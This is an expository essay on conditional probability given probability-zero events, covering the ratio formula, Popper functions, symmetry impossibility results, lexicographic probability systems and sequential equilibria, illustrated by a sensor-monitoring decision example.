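# Conditioning on probability-zero events: formal theories of surprise and what learned models do

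## What goes wrong when an agent learns something it gave probability zero?

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, such as the probability of rain tomorrow given dark clouds in the morning. In the standard account of learning from evidence, an agent (any person or machine that holds probabilities and acts on them) learns by conditioning. It starts with one set of probabilities, observes something, and moves to the probabilities conditional on that observation. The usual formula divides by the probability the agent gave the observation beforehand, so it has no answer when that probability was zero.

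Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, points out that such cases are critical in game theory, even though they may seem to be of little practical interest, because a player has to plan for moves that nobody was expected to make. They also come up in philosophers' work on "if" statements and in the part of artificial intelligence that deals with conclusions new information can overturn.

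### Events, measures and the ratio formula

Modern probability theory goes back to a short book that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. The theory starts from a set of outcomes, which should include everything one regards as possible beforehand. An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome is one of its members. Kolmogorov's example, translated in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006), is a coin flipped twice. There are four outcomes (HH, HT, TH and TT), and the event "the same face comes up both times" is the set containing HH and TT.

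A probability measure gives each event a number, under three rules. No number is below 0. The event that contains every outcome gets 1. If two events are disjoint, meaning they share no outcomes, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. With a fair die, each face gets 1/6, so rolling an even number gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

Kolmogorov strengthened the addition rule to cover infinite cases. Under his stronger rule, called countable additivity, the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A collection is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, the first head comes on flip 1 with probability 1/2, on flip 2 with probability 1/4, on flip 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability that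 the coin eventually lands heads is the sum of this infinite series, which is 1.

Shafer and Vovk show that Kolmogorov adopted countable additivity because it had proved expedient, not because he thought experience required it. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran discusses a lottery that picks one whole number, with every number equally likely. Countable additivity forbids such a lottery because the probabilities cannot sum to 1. If each number has the same positive probability, the sum exceeds 1, and if each has probability zero, the sum is zero. Some people find the lottery perfectly conceivable and would rather give up the rule.

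Conditioning itself takes two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. Say an agent learns that a fair die landed odd. It first drops the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 to zero. The remaining three faces have 1/6 each, which adds up to only 1/2, so the agent doubles them and each gets 1/3. Rescaling keeps proportions intact: if one surviving outcome was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards. The ratio formula does both steps at once:

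P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

For "lands 1" given "lands odd", this is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, as before. Textbooks require P(B) to be greater than zero. If P(B) = 0, then P(A and B) is also zero, because "A and B" is part of B, and the formula gives 0/0.

Saying that 0/0 equals some number x means that x times 0 equals 0, which is true of every x, so the arithmetic does not favour any probability between 0 and 1 over any other. The rescaling step also fails, because every outcome consistent with the evidence has probability zero, and multiplying zeros by any number cannot make them add up to 1.

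Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem. He thinks it shows that the ratio formula can't be what conditional probability means. His plainest evidence is P(B given B), which should be 1 for any B that could happen, but which the formula leaves undefined when P(B) = 0.

### Probability zero is not impossibility

These problems matter because an event can have probability zero and still be possible, so an agent can learn that it has happened.

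An infinitely fine dart must land somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured. The probability that it lands in a given stretch is the length of that stretch, which is 1/2 for the left half and 0.001 for a stretch one thousandth long. The exact point 1/4 lies inside stretches of length 0.001, 0.000001, and so on without end, so its probability is smaller than every positive real number. Because a probability measure takes only real values, that probability must be zero. The same is true of every other point, so wherever the dart lands, an event of probability zero has happened.

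This is consistent with countable additivity, which only covers collections whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The points on a line are uncountable, meaning that no such numbering reaches them all.

The result also holds when the dart isn't fair, as Easwaran shows with a short counting argument. At most n points can each have a probability above 1/n, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every point with positive probability is above 1/n for some whole number n, so there are only countably many such points. Whatever the probability measure, the remaining points, which make up almost the whole line, have probability zero.

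Kolmogorov noted in 1933 that although an impossible event has probability zero, an event with probability zero need not be impossible. We can only be practically certain that it won't happen on a particular single trial. It may still happen over a long series of trials.

Questions that condition on such events also seem to have sensible answers. Hájek asks how probable it is that the dart hit 1/4, given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4. The obvious answer is 1/2, but the ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

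### Where the zeros come from

**Continuous quantities.** The dart represents anything that varies continuously, such as time, position, voltage or temperature. Instruments don't report exact values of these quantities. A thermometer reading of 20.3 degrees represents a small interval, which has positive probability, and for a lot of engineering such intervals are enough. But Easwaran argues that scientists also ask about exact values. A physicist may want to know how the energy of a particle ejected from an atomic nucleus depends on its direction, and nearly all of the uncountably many possible directions have probability zero. One can refuse to model direction as continuous, but then one has to put a finite limit on every model of this kind, which is a large restriction to accept just to keep a formula.

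**Hypotheses the agent ruled out or never considered.** Conditioning itself gives probability zero to whatever the evidence rules out. Once an agent has learned that the die landed odd, "even" has probability zero. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent gives every possibility a positive probability, a requirement called regularity. Hájek notes that an agent violates regularity as soon as it conditions on anything it was uncertain about.

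The ratio formula also makes these zeros permanent. If P(H) = 0 and the evidence E has positive probability, then P(H given E) = 0 / P(E) = 0, however well H explains E. If P(E) = 0, the formula is undefined. So an agent that has wrongly ruled out a hypothesis cannot use the formula to recover it, whatever evidence it sees.

Hájek and Easwaran disagree about whether that second case is a real problem. Hájek thinks the probability of "even" given "even" should still be 1 after the agent has seen an odd number. Easwaran doubts that the question means anything. He compares it with the sentence "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did", which makes sense because we allow that we could be wrong about Oswald. If we had no doubt about Oswald, the sentence would be hard to interpret. He argues that nobody needs to update on something they have already eliminated. An agent that does have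 to take a belief back uses a separate process, in which it first gives up the belief and then conditions from the revised state.

This seems right for an agent whose certainties are all true. But if an agent is certain of something false, the evidence it excluded may actually arrive. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* defends one form of conditioning with theorems that still hold in this case. Having the agent revise its beliefs first doesn't solve the problem, since it still needs a rule for assigning probabilities in the revised state.

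A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is strictly different from one given probability zero. Hájek describes it as a probability gap, because the agent has assigned it no number at all. The agent therefore has no price for a bet on it, whereas it would pay nothing for a bet on a proposition with probability zero. A program can behave in much the same way in both cases. If it has a fixed list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, it has no probability left for anything else, and it will act as though everything outside the list had probability zero.

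People have long treated very small probabilities as zero on purpose. Shafer and Vovk trace the habit through several centuries. The French naturalist Buffon counted an event with probability 9,999/10,000 as morally certain. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov wrote that in practical questions we are forced to regard improbable events as impossible. In France, Émile Borel set thresholds, calling a probability of 10^-6 negligible on the human scale, 10^-15 on the scale of the Earth and 10^-50 on that of the cosmos.

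The rule applies only to an event that someone has singled out in advance. Any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10^-68, far below Borel's cosmic threshold, but every shuffle produces some order.

Computers make the same substitution automatically. The smallest positive number in the common double-precision format is about 5 × 10^-324, so a program that multiplies 400 probabilities of 0.1 together stores 0 instead of 10^-400. Programmers usually avoid this by storing the logarithms of probabilities. These zeros differ from the dart's because a correct ratio existed before rounding destroyed it.

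### The sensor example

A small case makes the failure concrete. A monitoring agent watches a door through a sensor, and it considers four worlds. Its main measure, the one it ordinarily uses, is as follows:

| World | Description | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| N | sensor sound, door shut | 0.9 |
| O | sensor sound, door open | 0.1 |
| B | sensor broken | 0 |
| T | sensor tampered with | 0 |

The dart has zero probability of hitting any given point because the points form a continuum. This example has only four worlds, so its zeros have a different source. The designer may have assumed that the sensor would work, or may have rounded tiny probabilities down to zero.

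Suppose first that the sensor reports "door open". This report would appear in O and in T, where an intruder could fake it, but not in N or B. It had probability 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, so the ratio formula applies and gives O a probability of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and T a probability of 0/0.1 = 0. The agent is now certain, perhaps wrongly, that the door is open and the sensor is sound.

Now suppose instead that the agent receives an error code that only B or T can produce. The event "error code" is the set containing B and T, and its probability is 0 + 0 = 0. Should the agent suspect tampering? The formula gives

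P(T given error code) = P(T and error code) / P(error code) = 0/0.

The zeroing step removes N and O, which held all of the agent's probability, so no probability is left to rescale. The agent can't even use the formula to conclude that the sensor is either broken or tampered with, although nothing else could have produced the code.

The agent should send a technician if the sensor is broken and a guard if someone has tampered with it. To choose, it needs to know how likely B is relative to T, but its main measure doesn't contain that information. Two designers could have written this same table even if one thought breakage was a hundred times as likely as tampering and the other thought the reverse. If the zeros came from rounding, the original estimates did contain the comparison. Suppose they were 0.00003 for B and 0.00001 for T, and the program kept only four decimal places. Before rounding,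 the probability of tampering given the code was 0.00001/0.00004, or 1/4. The agent can't calculate this from the rounded table.

So the agent needs something beyond its main measure, and there are four well-known proposals. Popper functions treat conditional probability as basic, so "T given error code" can have a value without being defined by division. A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of measures, in which a later measure matters only when the earlier ones give the condition probability zero or leave a comparison tied. Infinitesimal probabilities replace the zeros for B and T with positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, so the division is defined. Regular conditional probability, which suits continuous quantities like the dart's position, supplies a separate measure for each value of an observed variable and requires these measures to average back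 to the original one.

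## Can conditional probability be the basic notion?

The ratio formula defines conditional probabilities in terms of unconditional ones, so it divides by zero when the condition has probability zero. One can instead take conditional probability as basic, give a few axioms for it, and define an ordinary probability as a probability conditional on something certain.

### From Keynes to van Fraassen

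Halpern credits the first formal versions of this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, both in the 1930s. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi traced the idea back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1921 book on probability.

De Finetti held that every probability is conditional, because it depends on what the person judging knows at the time. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 assumes a lot about the coin and the toss.

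Popper wanted a calculus that allows conditions of probability zero for a different reason. Scientists constantly ask how probable an observation is if some universal law is true, and he believed that every such law has probability zero. He thought of a law as an endless series of single predictions, each with a probability below 1, and concluded that multiplying them together gives zero. Whiting (2014), who reconstructs this reasoning in *Applying Popper's Probability*, points out that an endless product of numbers below 1 doesn't have to be zero. For example, (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… equals 1/2. The multiplication argument is therefore faulty, but Popper's calculus doesn't depend on it.

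Rényi published what are essentially the modern axioms in 1955. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the name "Popper functions" in 1976.

### The axioms

In Halpern's version, a conditional probability takes two events, the one in question and the condition. It obeys three axioms:

1. **Certainty.** P(U given U) = 1.
2. **Additivity.** If V and W share no outcomes, then P(V or W given U) = P(V given U) + P(W given U).
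3. **Chain rule.** If V lies inside X, and X lies inside U, then P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U).

A fair die illustrates the chain rule. The event "lands 2" is contained in "lands even", which is contained in the set of all six outcomes. The probability of a 2 is therefore the probability of a 2 given an even roll (1/3) times the probability of an even roll (1/2), or 1/6.

The ratio formula follows from these axioms. Let U be the set of all outcomes, X the event B, and V the event "A and B". The chain rule then gives P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). If P(B) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. If P(B) is zero, any value of P(A given B) satisfies the equation, so the axioms allow P(A given B) to have a value even though the ratio formula is undefined.

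The axioms apply only to events on a list of permitted conditions, which never includes the empty event. A Popper space is a system of this kind whose list meets three further requirements, called closure conditions:

- Every permitted condition is itself an event to which the system can give a probability.
- Any event that contains a permitted condition is also permitted.
- If V has positive probability given a permitted condition U, then "V and U" is permitted.

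The last requirement means that if an agent thinks, after a surprise, that something may be true, the agent can then learn that it is true. Some game theorists drop the second requirement because they want to condition only on information that a player could receive during the game.

Popper's own axioms also allow impossible conditions, and give every event probability 1 under them. Whiting adds an axiom that extends this treatment to all conditions of probability zero, then objects that the resulting system makes every statement about a randomly chosen point on the equator certain, including contradictory ones. The objection depends on the added axiom. The sensor example shows that this axiom doesn't follow from Popper's, because it includes a condition of probability zero under which events have ordinary probabilities.

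### Solving the sensor example

All of the monitoring agent's probability was on N and O, where the sensor is sound, and the error code left only B (broken) and T (tampered with). Suppose the designer simply stipulates that

P(T given B or T) = 0.2.

By additivity, B gets the remaining 0.8. The agent now has an answer: breakage is four times as likely as tampering.

We should check that the new number fits with the old ones. Take the nested events {T}, {B, T} and {O, B, T}. The chain rule requires

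P(T given O, B or T) = P(T given B or T) × P(B or T given O, B or T).

The condition "O, B or T" has probability 0.1, all of it from O, so the ratio formula applies and gives "B or T" a probability of 0/0.1 = 0. The right-hand side is therefore 0.2 × 0 = 0, which matches the left-hand side, calculated directly as 0/0.1 = 0.

One number is enough to complete the system. Four worlds make 15 nonempty events, and the ratio formula covers the 12 that contain N or O. The other three are {B}, {T} and {B, T}. The certainty axiom settles {B} and {T}, because each contains only one world, which must have probability 1 given that event. The one number we had to choose was therefore for {B, T}.

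The check would also have worked with 0.7 or 0.999, because the designer's number is multiplied by zero. But the chain rule does constrain the probabilities of the zero-probability worlds relative to each other. Suppose we add a fifth world J, also with probability zero, in which someone is jamming the signal. If the designer thinks J has probability 0.5 given that the world is B, T or J, then B and T share the remaining 0.5, and T must have probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

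### Hájek's argument against the ratio formula

So far this shows only that one can start from conditional probabilities. Hájek argues that we should. The negative part of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People had the concept of conditional probability before they had the formula, so the formula is an analysis of that concept and could be wrong.
2. A correct analysis gives the right value wherever the concept has one.
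3. In some cases the conditional probability has a clear value and the ratio has none.
4. Therefore the ratio formula is not a correct analysis.

Many philosophers would reject premise 1, because they call the formula a definition, and a definition can't be wrong. Hájek agrees that anyone may define a symbol as they like. But the same philosophers also use conditional probability to explain evidence, learning and "if" sentences, where they rely on the words' ordinary meaning.

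The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hájek's examples include zero-probability conditions, such as the dart's landing point, and conditions that may have no probability at all. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even though we know nothing about Joe and may have no probability for his tossing the coin. Quantum mechanics gives a probability for each result of a measurement, given that a physicist makes it, but no probability for the physicist deciding to make it. People choosing between actions need to know how likely each consequence is given each action, but several philosophers think people cannot sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding.

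One reply is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, we know their weights are equal without knowing what they weigh. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, but in Joe's case the unconditional probabilities don't exist, so they have no ratio.

Another reply is to represent an undecided person by a set of probability functions, one for each way of filling the gap. The ratio is 1/2 in every one of them. Hájek says that this is a new analysis, not the ratio formula. It also looks circular, since the person's conditional judgments help determine which functions belong in the set.

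Hájek still requires conditional probability to equal the ratio whenever both terms of the ratio exist and the denominator is positive. He concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion because any unconditional probability equals a probability conditional on something necessarily true, but many conditional probabilities can't be derived from unconditional ones.

The argument seems convincing in Joe's case, but the condition there is a probability gap (it has no assigned probability), not an event with probability zero. Such cases support taking conditional probability as basic, but they don't show that conditional probabilities have definite values for every zero-probability condition. Hájek needs examples like the dart to show that.

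The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2011) gives a shorter argument that does concern events of probability zero. Two random quantities can have the same unconditional probabilities even if the second can never be exactly 1/2, because removing one point of probability zero changes no unconditional probability. Given that the result is 1/2 or 3/4, the first quantity has an even chance of being 1/2, and the second has no chance. If that's right, no formula that uses only unconditional probabilities can give the correct answer in both cases. Pruss adds that this doesn't matter for a probability theorist's purposes.

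### Ordinary probabilities don't constrain the fallback

The freedom to choose 0.2 or 0.999 in the sensor example is general. In *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, Pruss (2015) notes that any ordinary probability function can be extended to a Popper function, usually in more than one way. This result assumes the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory. Pruss then shows how weakly the two parts of a Popper function are related.

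Any two Popper functions P and Q on the same events can be combined into a third Popper function, R, if both permit every nonempty event as a condition. R takes its value from P when P gives the condition positive probability, and from Q when P gives it probability zero. Pruss calls R a "frankenfunction".

The proof is short. For any single condition, R copies either P or Q throughout, so certainty and additivity hold. That leaves the chain rule, for V inside X inside U:

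- If U is null, then X is null too, because it lies inside U. All three values come from Q, which obeys the chain rule.
- If X is not null, then neither is U. All three values come from P, which also obeys it.
- If U is not null but X is, then P gives both X and V probability zero given U. The rule reads 0 = R(V given X) × 0, which is true whatever Q says about V given X.

So two agents can agree about everything to which they give positive probability and still disagree completely after a surprise. Two monitoring agents could make identical predictions until the error code appears, then give tampering probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99, without either violating an axiom.

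Pruss considers this a problem for Popper functions. In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2018) address a related worry, that such values might have no connection to anything we would recognise as probability. They prove that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to another kind of probability function, which they find easier to recognise as a probability. This supports treating the values as probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether the value should be 0.2 or 0.99.

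*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) traces the ambiguity to the measure itself, which assigns zero to both a null event and the empty event and so doesn't distinguish them. For the sensor, this freedom is partly what we wanted, since the comparison between B and T had to come from outside the main measure. But the axioms are weak as a theory of rational belief, because they require only that an agent's fallback beliefs be coherent, not that they be sensible.

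### When symmetry asks for too much

Adding symmetry requirements can narrow the choice, and symmetry is why 1/2 seemed the obvious answer in Hájek's dart example. But Pruss has shown that such requirements can conflict with each other, and sometimes can't hold at all.

The conflict is easiest to see with a fair coin and a sequence of tosses that has no beginning and no end. Let H1 be heads on tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and H2 heads on tosses 2, 3, 4 and so on. Given H2, only toss 1 is still open, so H1 should have probability 1/2. But sliding the whole sequence along by one place turns H2 into H1. If events that we can slide onto each other must be equally probable, given any condition that contains both, then

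P(H1 given H2) = P(H2 given H2) = 1.

*Popper functions and infinite sequences* (Pruss, 2013) starts from a milder requirement, that probabilities should stay the same when we transform the event and the condition together. It proves that if the transformations include reversing the order of the tosses, no Popper function satisfies this requirement and also gives H1 a probability of 1/2 given H2.

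Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries [corrected]*, works out exactly when the stronger kind of symmetry is possible for a full conditional probability, meaning one that permits every nonempty event as a condition. The obstacle is a paradoxical set: one that we can cut into two parts, each of which we can cut into finitely many pieces and move around to rebuild the entire original set. If E is such a set, symmetry gives each part probability 1 given E, and the two parts together get 2. A symmetric full conditional probability exists exactly when there is no nonempty paradoxical set. Some of the results are as follows:

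| Situation | Symmetry | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite set of outcomes | Any | Yes |
| Lottery over all integers | Shifting every number equally | Yes |
| Lottery over all integers | Every reordering | No |
| Dart on a line segment | Sliding | Yes |
| Spinner on a circle | Rotation | Yes |
| Dart on a square | Sliding and turning | No |
| Point on a sphere | Rotation | No |
| Endless coin tosses in both directions | Shifting | Yes |
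| Endless coin tosses in both directions | Shifting, and swapping heads and tails on finitely many tosses | No |

Popper's axioms allow a way to avoid the paradox on the sphere, by treating a paradoxical set as if it were impossible and giving everything probability 1 conditional on it. But the closure conditions then require every point in that set to count as impossible too, and rotation extends this to every point on the sphere and every finite set of points. Given that a random point landed at one of two places, the claim that it landed at the first then has probability 1, and so does its denial. Symmetry thus makes a Popper function trivial, because the values it assigns on these conditions carry no information.

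The milder symmetry requirement allows lotteries that hardly anyone would call fair. Pruss describes a lottery over the integers that satisfies this requirement under shifts and treats any two tickets as equally likely. Yet if the winner is either a negative number or one of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, it is certain not to be negative.

These results count against Popper functions as a general account of uniform chances. It's hard to see why symmetric conditional probabilities should be possible for a dart thrown at a line but not for one thrown at a square. Ordinary real-valued probability is symmetric in both cases, but it leaves some sets without a probability and gives zero to many possible events.

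### Are they worth the trouble?

In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold concludes that probabilities given zero-probability conditions are mostly more trouble than they are worth. He starts with the dart example, where 1/2 had seemed the obvious answer.

Suppose that a number's probability density, the probability per unit of length near a point, is 2x at each point x between 0 and 1. A tiny interval around 3/4 is then three times as probable as an equally tiny one around 1/4. Many people would therefore say that 3/4 is three times as probable as 1/4, given that the number is one of the two. Now let X be the position of the original fair dart and Y its square root, which has this density. X is 1/4 exactly when Y is 1/2, and X is 3/4 exactly when Y is about 0.866. Given that X is either 1/4 or 3/4, comparing densities for X gives a probability of 1/2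 that it is 1/4. Comparing densities for Y gives 1/(1 + 1.732), or about 0.37, for the same event under the same condition.

We can avoid the contradiction by ruling that all points in a finite set are equally probable given that set, as long as each point originally had probability zero. But then, even if a distribution has a very sharp peak at 1/2, the points 1/2 and 9/10 are equally probable given that one of them is the result. Myrvold argues that the original answer came from a symmetry we chose to impose, not from the problem.

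Myrvold also discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Cian Dorr in which shifting alone produces conflicting probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin every day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. One claim is "heads on every past day", and the other is "heads today and on every future day". If the tosses are independent and we treat past and future alike, the claim about the past is twice as probable, because it doesn't need heads today. Given that one of the two claims is true, the claim about the past therefore has probability 2/3. Tomorrow, "every past day" will include today's toss, and the claim about the future will no longer depend on it. Our original probabilities will then give the claim about the past only 1/3, although we will have learned nothing. Dorr keeps the symmetry between days and accepts that, given heads on every past day, today's toss is certain to be heads.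 Myrvold would rather leave these conditional probabilities undefined.

Science seems to condition on probability-zero events all the time. Statisticians routinely calculate the probability of data given an exact value of some unknown quantity, and that value usually has probability zero. Myrvold replies that we can treat these numbers as tools for calculating other probabilities. Suppose a ball lands at a random distance x from the left edge of a table one metre wide, and a second ball then has probability x of landing to the left of the first. We can call x a conditional probability, or we can just say that, for any range of positions, the probability that the first ball lands in that range and the second lands to its left is the integral of x over the range. For the left half of the table, this is 1/8. Both descriptions give the same predictions. Myrvold accepts that calling x a conditional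 probability does no harm here, because the procedure singles out the first ball's position as what we condition on.

In 2014 Myrvold didn't know whether any system of conditional probabilities could allow conditioning on every measurable subset of a sphere and still respect all the sphere's rotations. Pruss's theorem shows that none can. The theorem applies to measurable sets because the obstacle can always be found among countable sets, which are measurable. It also covers Myrvold's weaker version of symmetry, because every rotation of a sphere is a combination of two half-turns, and for transformations built from half-turns the weaker requirement implies the stronger one.

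Myrvold's caution seems justified for continuous quantities, but it is less useful to the monitoring agent. The statistician's data have positive probability, so conditioning on them works as usual, whereas the agent's evidence, the error code, had probability zero. An undefined answer doesn't help the agent choose between sending a technician and sending a guard. Myrvold could reasonably say that the designer shouldn't have assigned probability zero to something that could happen, but that advice comes too late once the code has arrived.

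The impossibility theorems don't affect this agent either, since it considers only four worlds, and finite cases allow any symmetry. The mixing result does affect it. Nothing in the agent's ordinary probabilities supports 0.2 over 0.99, so the designer needs separate grounds for the number, such as repair records from similar sensors. Myrvold asks anyone who uses these probabilities to state which conditions have values and what the values are, and with four worlds the designer can do that by writing down one number.

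## Can an agent keep a ranked list of fallback theories?

The monitoring agent lacked a probability for tampering (T) given that the sensor is either broken (B) or tampered with. The designer can give the agent a second probability measure to use when its main one fails, a third in case the second fails, and so on, rather than supplying only the missing number.

### How the list works

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) illustrates lexicographic probability systems with a die that might come to rest on an edge or a corner. The first measure gives each of the 6 faces probability 1/6, the second gives each of the 12 edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the 8 corners 1/8. An edge is then infinitely less likely than a face, and a corner infinitely less likely than an edge, but the agent rules out none of them.

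To compare two actions, the agent calculates the expected utility of each (the average value of its results, weighted by probability) under every measure on the list. It prefers the action with the higher expected utility under the first measure where the two differ.

Suppose one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on 2 or on any edge. Under the main measure, the bets are worth v/6 and 1/6 dollars, so the agent takes the first if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie, and the agent compares them under the second measure. There the edges make the second bet worth $1 and the first worth $0, so the agent takes the second bet, and no value of v makes it indifferent.

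The conditioning rule is also simple. The agent drops every measure that gives the evidence probability zero, applies the ratio formula to each of the others, and keeps them in order. For the sensor, the designer's list might be as follows:

| Measure | N (sound, shut) | O (sound, open) | B (broken) | T (tampered with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

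The error code leaves only B and T, so the agent drops the main measure. The fallback measure gives the code probability 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so tampering has probability 0.2/1 = 0.2. The agent can now use these probabilities to decide whom to send. If sending a technician is worth 10 when the sensor is broken, and sending a guard is worth 30 when someone has tampered with it, the expected values are 8 and 6, so the agent sends the technician. If sending the guard is worth 50, the expected values are 8 and 10, so it sends the guard.

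O and T can each produce the report "door open". The report has positive probability under both measures, so both measures stay on the list. The main measure now gives O probability 1, and the fallback gives T probability 1. The agent acts as if the door is open, but if two responses are equally good in that case, it picks the one that works better against tampering.

An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility ignores worlds of probability zero, so it may choose an action that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with a lexicographic system never chooses such an action, as long as every world has positive probability under at least one theory on the list.

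*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies an agent that uses the first measure on its list that gives the evidence positive probability, and ignores the rest. After the error code, this one-measure agent and the lexicographic agent both give tampering a probability of 0.2, but they can behave differently before it. If two precautions differ only in how well they work against tampering, the lexicographic agent already prefers the better one, while the one-measure agent is indifferent until it learns that something is wrong.

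### Likelier by less than any real amount

Halpern describes a list whose second measure only breaks ties. The main measure gives each of two worlds probability 1/2, and the second measure gives world 1 all the probability.

A bet that pays 1 in world 1 is worth 1/2 under the main measure and 1 under the second. A bet that pays 1 in world 2 is worth 1/2 under the main measure and 0 under the second, so the agent prefers to bet on world 1. But if the prize for world 2 rises to any r above 1, even 1.000001, that bet is worth r/2 under the main measure, which is more than 1/2, and the agent switches to it.

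World 1 is therefore more likely than world 2, but by less than any positive real number. No single real-valued measure gives these preferences, because if world 1 had a probability even slightly above 1/2, some small increase in the prize for world 2 would fail to change the agent's mind. Halpern notes that a system of basic conditional probabilities can't represent these preferences either.

### Hypotheses discarded in turn

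We can naturally think of the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent uses its main hypothesis until it observes something that hypothesis gave probability zero, then discards it and moves to the next.

Halpern's two-world list doesn't fit this description because its main measure gives both worlds positive probability, so no observation could make the agent discard that measure. The measures can work as successive hypotheses only if their supports (the outcomes they give positive probability) overlap very little.

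Blume and colleagues illustrate the problem with overlapping supports using a coin that can land heads, tails or on its edge. The main measure gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second gives heads and the edge 1/2 each, so heads is in both supports. One bet pays 2 on heads, and another pays 1 on heads or tails. Both are worth 1 under the main measure. Under the second, the bet on heads is worth 1 and the other is worth 1/2, so the agent prefers the bet on heads. If the other bet also pays 2 when the coin lands on its edge, its value under the second measure rises to 3/2, and the agent's preference reverses. The prize on the edge thus overturns a preference based on the payoffs for heads and tails, even though each of those is infinitely likelier than the edge.

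One can remove the overlap by splitting heads into two worlds, an honest toss that lands heads and a dishonest toss that always does. The second measure then covers only the dishonest toss and the edge. But if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can settle a bet between them, so the agent's choices can't reveal how probable it thinks each is.

With finitely many worlds, it is enough that the supports don't overlap. The sensor list meets this condition, and Dominiak and colleagues prove that such lists give the same conditional probabilities as the chain-rule systems from the previous section.

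Infinite cases need a looser condition. In the dart example, every point on the line could have a fallback measure that puts all its probability on that point. The main measure gives each of these points probability zero, but together they fill the line, so no part of the line belongs to the main measure alone. Halpern therefore also considers lists in which earlier hypotheses give probability zero to the outcomes reserved for later ones, but not necessarily the other way round.

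### Moves that nobody expected

An agent deciding alone can often ignore events of probability zero until one happens. Hammond (1992) explains in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* why players in a game can't. In his example, the first player can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or pass the move to the second player, who chooses whether both get 2 or both get 0.

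Suppose the first player plans to stop and the second plans to choose 0. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. The second player's bad plan doesn't lower their payoff because the first player never passes. But the first player stops only because of what would happen after passing, and passing has probability zero. Whether stopping is sensible depends on what the second player would really do if the first player passed.

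In Hammond's game the answer is obvious, because 2 is better than 0. The question is harder if the second player can't see exactly what the first has done. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market. It can stay out, enter prepared or enter unprepared. The existing seller sees whether the company has entered but not whether it is prepared, and must fight or yield. The payoffs, with the company's first, are:

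| Company's move | Seller fights | Seller yields |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Enters prepared | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Enters unprepared | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the company stays out because the seller would fight. Let q be the probability that the company is unprepared, given that it has entered. Fighting is worth 2q to the seller and yielding is worth 1, so fighting makes sense only if q is at least 1/2. But the company never enters in this equilibrium, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 for q.

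Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of a best plan for the rest of the game, even at points the equilibrium never reaches, so players need beliefs at those points too. In a sequential equilibrium, these beliefs must be explainable by what Pimienta, in *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments*, calls "small trembles". One assumes that every player might make any available move by mistake, calculates beliefs with the ratio formula, and lets the probabilities of the mistakes shrink to zero.

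For example, suppose the company enters by mistake, unprepared with probability 0.003 and prepared with probability 0.001. Then q is 0.003/0.004, or 3/4. Dividing both probabilities by the same number leaves q unchanged, so it is still 3/4 in the limit as they shrink to zero. Fighting is then worth 1.5 to the seller, more than the 1 from yielding, so the company is right to stay out. If we swap the two probabilities, q is 1/4 and fighting is worth 0.5. The seller would yield, so the company would do better to enter, and the equilibrium fails.

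The mistakes can also shrink at different rates. If prepared entry has probability t and unprepared entry has probability t², then q is t²/(t + t²), which goes to zero as t does. A lexicographic system would put staying out in the first measure, prepared entry in the second and unprepared entry in the third.

Trembles can justify any value of q in this game, so they don't determine what the seller should believe. But when several players are watching, their beliefs have to come from the same trembles, so two sellers who see the same entry must agree about q.

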